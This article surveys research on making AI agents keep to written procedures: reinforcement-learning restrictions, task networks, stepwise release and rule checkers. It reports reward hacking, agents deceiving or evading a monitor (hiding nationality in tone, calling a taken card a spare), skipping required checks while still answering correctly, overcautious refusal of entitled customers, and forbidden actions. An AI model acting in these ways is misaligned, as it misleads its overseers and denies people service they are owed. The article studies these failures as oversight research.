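Even when the outline is fixed, the agent can choose how to carry out any subroutine it learns. If wait-for-guard became a learned subroutine with a penalty for every minute, the robot might learn to block the way to the coffee machine because the guard then opens the door sooner. The program would still record an ordinary wait. A planner also leaves open how its actions are carried out, but a reinforcement learner actively searches those possibilities for reward.

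MONA has a similar gap within a single step. In the programming environment, the agent could still write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the stored answers, all in one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. If the courier proposed "get into the lab" as one step, an overseer might approve it without learning about the card. Small steps don't help when the overseer fails to understand something, and the agent still has an incentive to influence how the overseer judges the current step. A robot that describes the card as a spare could earn approval for taking it.

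Good behaviour under either kind of restriction is also weak evidence about what a network has learned to pursue. The courier signs every day because its program contains that step, so its record doesn't show whether it would sign without the program. MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning provides. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers have given a model a character of its own, it may pursue reward hacks that this training never encouraged.

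In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still didn't mention it and went on hiding it in the tone of its summaries. The researchers think the model probably tended to avoid the subject before reinforcement learning began. Someone who saw only the summaries could easily have credited the monitor for the agent's failure to mention nationality.

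## Do language-model agents keep to written procedures?

A language-model agent usually receives its standard operating procedure as text in a prompt. It acts by calling tools, which are programs that search a database, issue a refund or open a door, and the text alone can't stop it from calling the wrong one. OpenAI faced a similar problem in September 2026, when it shelved a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

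### Three ways to impose a procedure

Suppose a language model now controls the courier robot and can call each of the ten actions as a tool. The lab can put the whole register procedure in the prompt. It can keep the procedure in a separate program that gives the model one step at a time. Or it can let the model decide what to do and have a program check each call against a set of rules before it runs.

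| | What the software guarantees | What the lab has to hope for |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure in the prompt | The model has the text | The model follows every step and leaves the card alone |
| One step at a time | The model gets the steps in the author's order, each one only after it reports finishing the last | The reports are true, and the model does nothing else in between |
| Rules checked before each action | An action that breaks a rule doesn't run | The rules cover every bad action, and the model goes on to do the job |

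None of these is as strict as HTN planning, because a language model can call any tool it has. The lab could come closer by offering the model only the tools that the current step needs.

Rules can also make the robot do something that the delivery doesn't require. If ask-guard may not run until sign-register has run during the same delivery, a model that forgets the signature gets an error, and yesterday's signature doesn't count. But the checking program can't sign the register itself, so a model that ignores the error leaves the robot standing in the hall with the parcel. (Developers can also train a model to prefer acceptable steps, as MONA does, but training leaves the finished model's actions unrestricted.)

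### A task network around a language model

Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, describe ProcLLM, a system from the US Naval Research Laboratory that uses a task network to direct a language model. The agent works on a handful of files. It can read the request, the rules of the problem and a description of the tools, and it can write to a notes file and an answer file. For some problems it can also write a program, which the system runs. The system keeps a list of tasks and works through it as follows:

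1. It takes the first task on the list. If a method matches, the system replaces the task with the method's subtasks, and repeats this until no method matches the first task.
2. The language model sees that task, the state of the files and the result of its last action. It chooses to read a file, overwrite one, add to one, or ask for verification.
3. If the model asks for verification, a separate call to a language model judges whether the task is finished. The method's author has written the condition for this in plain English.
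4. If the task is finished, the system removes it and moves to the next. Otherwise the first model receives feedback and tries again.

For a travel request, the top task breaks down into understanding the request, choosing an outbound flight, choosing a return flight and choosing a hotel. The outbound flight counts as chosen when the notes contain the number and cost of a flight that fits the date and the traveller's preferences.

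ProcLLM's methods have no preconditions, and the system takes the first one that matches a task, so a second method for the same task would never run. The system doesn't search or backtrack. In practice the network is a nested checklist that fixes the model's current task but not its actions. For example, the model can fill in the final answer while its current task is to write down a flight. Like the declared effects that HTN-MAKER learns from, the verification conditions describe results, so a signature from an earlier delivery could satisfy them.

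Hsiao and colleagues tested the system on 43 requests for trips to a single destination. Each column in the table counts the requests that the agent handled correctly up to that point. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| | Outbound flight | Return flight too | Hotel too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 70b, no network | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 70b, human-written network | 54% | 42% | 12% |
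| GPT-oss 120b, no network | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-oss 120b, human-written network | 81% | 61% | 40% |

The pattern held in the other three domains. On 20 problems that asked for a dish the agent could make from given ingredients, a network raised the share solved by GPT-oss 120b from 0% to 25%, and by a version of Nemotron tuned for programming from 50% to 80%. As Blocks World problems grew from three blocks to nine, GPT-oss 120b still solved 70% with a human-written network, compared with under 5% without one. The much smaller GPT-oss 20b with a network also beat the 120b model without one in Blocks World and at one size of a game about surrounding a target on a map.

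Hsiao and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write networks for the last two domains, using the problem description and two example entries. These networks gave better results than no network, but how they compared with the human-written networks varied. The researchers found them less specific than the human-written ones.

The zeros in the table probably exaggerate what a network adds. Without one, GPT-oss 120b often read the request and the problem description, then reread both until it ran out of its 100 turns, because it never took notes. Other models took notes without being told to. Hsiao and colleagues were able to reduce the problem in domains such as Blocks World by adding "have notes on the request" to the goal. Some of the gain therefore came from making up for one model's failure to take notes in one setup, and a better baseline would have narrowed the gap. All the models were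 small or medium-sized ones that anyone can download.

Programs written by people checked the final answers, so the success rates are sound. But those rates don't measure whether the model followed the procedure. If it skipped a task and the verifying model accepted its work anyway, the run still counted as a success as long as the answer was right.

Higher success doesn't require human-written methods either. *ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lets the language model divide household jobs into its own subgoals. With Qwen 2.5 72B, it completed 61% of 100 test jobs, compared with 31% for a standard agent that handles each job as one long sequence. Smaller tasks seem to help a language model whoever defines them, so a lab that writes methods to control how the work gets done needs evidence about the steps the agent took, not just its success rate.

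### Right answers without the procedure

Early benchmarks of procedure-following mostly counted right answers. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), from Amazon, contains more than 1,800 tasks in ten industries. A language model drafted the procedures and people checked them. Two common agent designs completed 27% and 48% of the tasks on average. Later results were higher, at 72% for Claude 4 Opus but only 63% for the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

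Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, ran four open-weight models in 13 domains of this benchmark, for 15,475 trials in total, and recorded which tools each agent called. The most striking results come from a finance domain in which the agent has to run a series of checks on a company. The table shows how many of the 90 tasks each model got right with the procedure in its prompt, and how many of those it got right while bypassing the procedure. The last two columns give the same counts when a server released the procedure one step at a time.

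| Model | Prompt: right | Of these, bypassed | Stepwise: right | Of these, bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 | 39 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 | 54 | 0 |

With the procedure in the prompt, each model called fewer than half of the expected tools for 31% to 49% of its right answers. Schabert and Peters say that the models ran none of the required checks in these cases, but their measure doesn't establish that. The prompt was still the more accurate option for all four models, and switching would lose half of DeepSeek's right answers. An auditor who needs to know that the checks were done would choose to switch anyway.

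Finance is an extreme case. Across 12 domains, agents with the procedure in the prompt bypassed it and still got the right answer in between 2.1% and 4.5% of trials.

When agents depart from a procedure, they mostly leave things out. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turned manuals of up to 16,644 words into 285 tasks with automatic checks, such as "the agent looks up the stock before it assigns someone to fetch the item". A language model wrote the checks and, separately, a formal model of the manual's rules. A solver then searched for sequences of calls that satisfied the checks but broke the formal model, or the reverse, so that the system could repair mistakes in either. The researchers also inspected every task that passed.

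Six language models each attempted every task five times, and none came close to full compliance. Of 10,895 failed checks, 76% failed because the agent never made a required call, or never made the call that another was supposed to come before or after. Weaker models also tended to change a record before looking anything up. For the courier, a missing signature is therefore a more likely failure than a stolen card, and a rule that only forbids actions would not catch a missing signature.

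### Releasing one step at a time

In the stepwise version, Schabert and Peters gave the agent a tool called run_sop that returns one instruction per call. The agent carries it out with its ordinary tools, reports what it did, and receives the next one. The text of the procedure was the same in both conditions. The next table gives results for the 12 domains in which the researchers could measure adherence.

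| Model | Kept to the procedure: prompt | Stepwise | Right and kept to it: prompt | Stepwise | Change in all right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | 61.0% | 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 78.6% | 79.0% | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 84.8% | 82.0% | −2.9 from the procedure-following runs, −4.7 overall |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 85.5% | 83.8% | −3.8 |

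Correct answers that bypassed the procedure fell to between 0.2% and 0.3% of trials. The smallest model gained the most because it had often failed to follow a long document but could follow one instruction at a time. The three larger models lost a little accuracy but produced a record of each step.

An agent counts as having kept to the procedure if it calls at least half of the expected tools, in any order and with any inputs. By this loose standard, a courier that followed the register procedure but never signed would pass, having called six of the seven tools. When the researchers required every expected tool, stepwise release lowered adherence from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. They couldn't settle which result is right, because the benchmark doesn't list the tools that each task needs, and each list they could reconstruct favoured one side. The evidence that stepwise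 release improves adherence is therefore good for the small model and uncertain for the capable ones.

The server also controls only the instructions. For dangerous-goods classification, which is a straight sequence of steps, GLM went from six different sequences of tool calls to one. But Ministral took more distinct routes through the procedures than before, and its count of routes for video classification rose from 44 to 85. All four models followed the prompt's instruction to call run_sop first and not to improvise, but the server did not enforce it.

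Stepwise release makes the quality of the written procedure more important. In pilot runs of a customer-service procedure, the agent often escalated cases it should have marked as resolved, because the text listed escalation first. The step records showed where the runs went wrong, and a second agent reordered the options in under a minute. The accuracy gap between stepwise release and the prompt then shrank from 14 points to 4. Schabert and Peters did this debugging on the same tasks they later used for evaluation, so the final procedures may suit those tasks unusually well.

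Rewriting a procedure helped even when the procedure stayed in the prompt. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 61% to 83% once the text named the exact tool for each step, its inputs, the decision thresholds and the unusual cases. Adding words such as "MUST" without these details made almost no difference. The clearer text also made it easier to infer an answer without following the steps, and the share of right answers reached by bypassing the procedure rose from 0.3% to 5.1%.

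In one domain, following the procedure lowered the score because a tool was broken. The benchmark's barcode checker disagreed with the answer key in 41% of cases. DeepSeek scored 45% when it used the checker's results, as the procedure required, and 57% when it ignored them and read the answer from the input data. The researchers excluded the domain, but workplaces also have broken tools. An agent that follows the procedure will repeat a tool's errors, but it will do so consistently, which makes them possible to trace.

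A stepwise run also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much as a prompted one and took more than twice as long, because the agent sends the whole conversation again at each step.

### Checking every action

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) let the model plan freely but check its tool calls against rules in temporal logic, similar to those TLPlan applies to partial plans. A rule might allow a refund only after an approval and only up to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, the checker rejects the call before it runs and returns a short explanation, and the agent can try something else. A rule can also require a particular next action after some event, in which case the checker rejects every other action until the agent takes the required one.

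Each rule comes with an assumption about the environment, for example that the policy service supplies valid authorisations. After a failure, an investigator can then see whether the agent broke the rule or the environment broke the assumption. A language model drafts the rules from the written policy, a program checks them for conflicts, and people review them.

Xiao and colleagues compared this with three alternatives on SOPBench (unrelated to Amazon's SOP-Bench), a benchmark with seven customer-service domains. Some tasks involve a request the policy permits, and others a request it forbids. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

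| | Completed permitted tasks | Blocked forbidden tasks | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| Rules checked by a program | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Prompting made the agent careful, but it also led it to refuse customers who were entitled to what they asked for. This got worse as policies grew. The prompted agent completed 87% of the permitted tasks when the policy had one or two conditions, and 18% when it had ten or more. The second model blocked almost everything. With the rule checker, completion never fell below 77% and blocking never fell below 92%, however many conditions applied.

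The difference was larger with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The prompted agent blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the checker still blocked 98% because its verdicts don't depend on the model. The agent's completion rate on permitted tasks did depend on the model, and it fell from 90% to 68% with the checker in place.

Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, and their program grew out of that company's software, so an independent repetition would be valuable. The result also depends heavily on how complete the rules are. When the researchers replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had done something forbidden, the same rules caught only 75%. The researchers attribute nearly all the misses to requirements that the rules don't cover.

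The checker examines little besides tool calls. In a replay of attacks that hide instructions in emails or search results, 82% of the attacks it missed involved no malicious tool call. Some worked through the agent's written reply.

Xiao and colleagues also used the rules to grade finished runs from another customer-service benchmark, τ²-bench. Depending on the domain, Claude 3.7 solved between 25% and 60% of the tasks on all four attempts, but it never did so without breaking a rule. Nearly all its successful runs broke the policies' rule against messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, its scores for solving tasks while following the rules were 59%, 26% and 19%, almost as high as for success alone. Another model, o4-mini, often acted before looking up the customer's data usage, which is more likely to hurt someone. A single compliance score doesn't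 distinguish between these violations, so a lab has to decide which rules matter before it can interpret the score.

### Does imposed structure hold stronger models back?

A capable model may do better with the whole procedure in view, since it can compare steps, notice a mistake and prepare for what comes later. The stepwise experiment partly supports this, since all three larger models lost accuracy. The procedure's author wants part of that loss, because it comes from right answers that had bypassed the procedure. Such answers made up 2.1 of the 3.8 points that Kimi lost, and the other 1.7 could be chance. For GLM, more than half of the loss came from runs that had followed the procedure.

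The largest losses came in domains with many branches. In video classification, the share of right answers from procedure-following runs fell from 83% to 65% for Kimi and from 84% to 53% for GLM. Schabert and Peters attribute these losses to the model's inability to look ahead. Their server released the steps without using earlier results to choose between branches, as preconditions do in HTN methods. They propose that a future server should select the next step based on what the tools return. If their explanation is right, some of the losses came from the crude way the server structured the task, and a server that worked more like a planner might avoid them, though nobody has tested this yet.

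A model that can look ahead can also make up for gaps in the text. If no step in the courier's procedure closes the lab door, a model that can read the entire procedure might close it or at least mention it. A model that sees one step at a time puts down the parcel, reports that it has done so, and is told that there are no more steps.

Web browsing gives the objection further support. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, gave three small models correct human-written plans for tasks on live websites. Success was still low, at 36% for GPT-5 nano, 29% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models had the correct next step but often clicked the wrong thing, and about a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page. When GPT-5 nano wrote its own plan and revised it once after exploring the site, the plan became less like the human one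 and the model completed more subgoals. Exploring an unfamiliar website gives an agent information that a person writing the plan in advance lacks.

Checking actions seems to hinder a capable agent the least, because it doesn't prescribe a route. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 90% of permitted tasks with the checker and 91% with no procedure. However, the checker guarantees less about what the agent does where no rule applies.

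Stronger models may also need less supervision. In the recorded SOPBench runs, which had no outside control, Xiao and colleagues found 14 forbidden outcomes for GPT-5 and 3 for o1, compared with 417 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

More capable models don't necessarily take fewer shortcuts. Kimi K2.5, the most capable model in the stepwise experiment, followed the procedure in 95% of its prompted runs overall. But in the finance domain, it skipped the required checks in 48% of its correct answers, compared with 44% for Ministral, the smallest model. A model that can infer the answer doesn't need the checks to reach it, so greater ability might make such omissions more common.

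None of these experiments imposed a procedure on the strongest commercial models of 2026. Schabert and Peters tested only open-weight models, ProcLLM used even smaller models, and the live test of the rule checker used two of Google's lighter models from 2025. It is therefore unknown how much accuracy the strongest models would lose under an imposed procedure, or how often they would skip a step when left alone.
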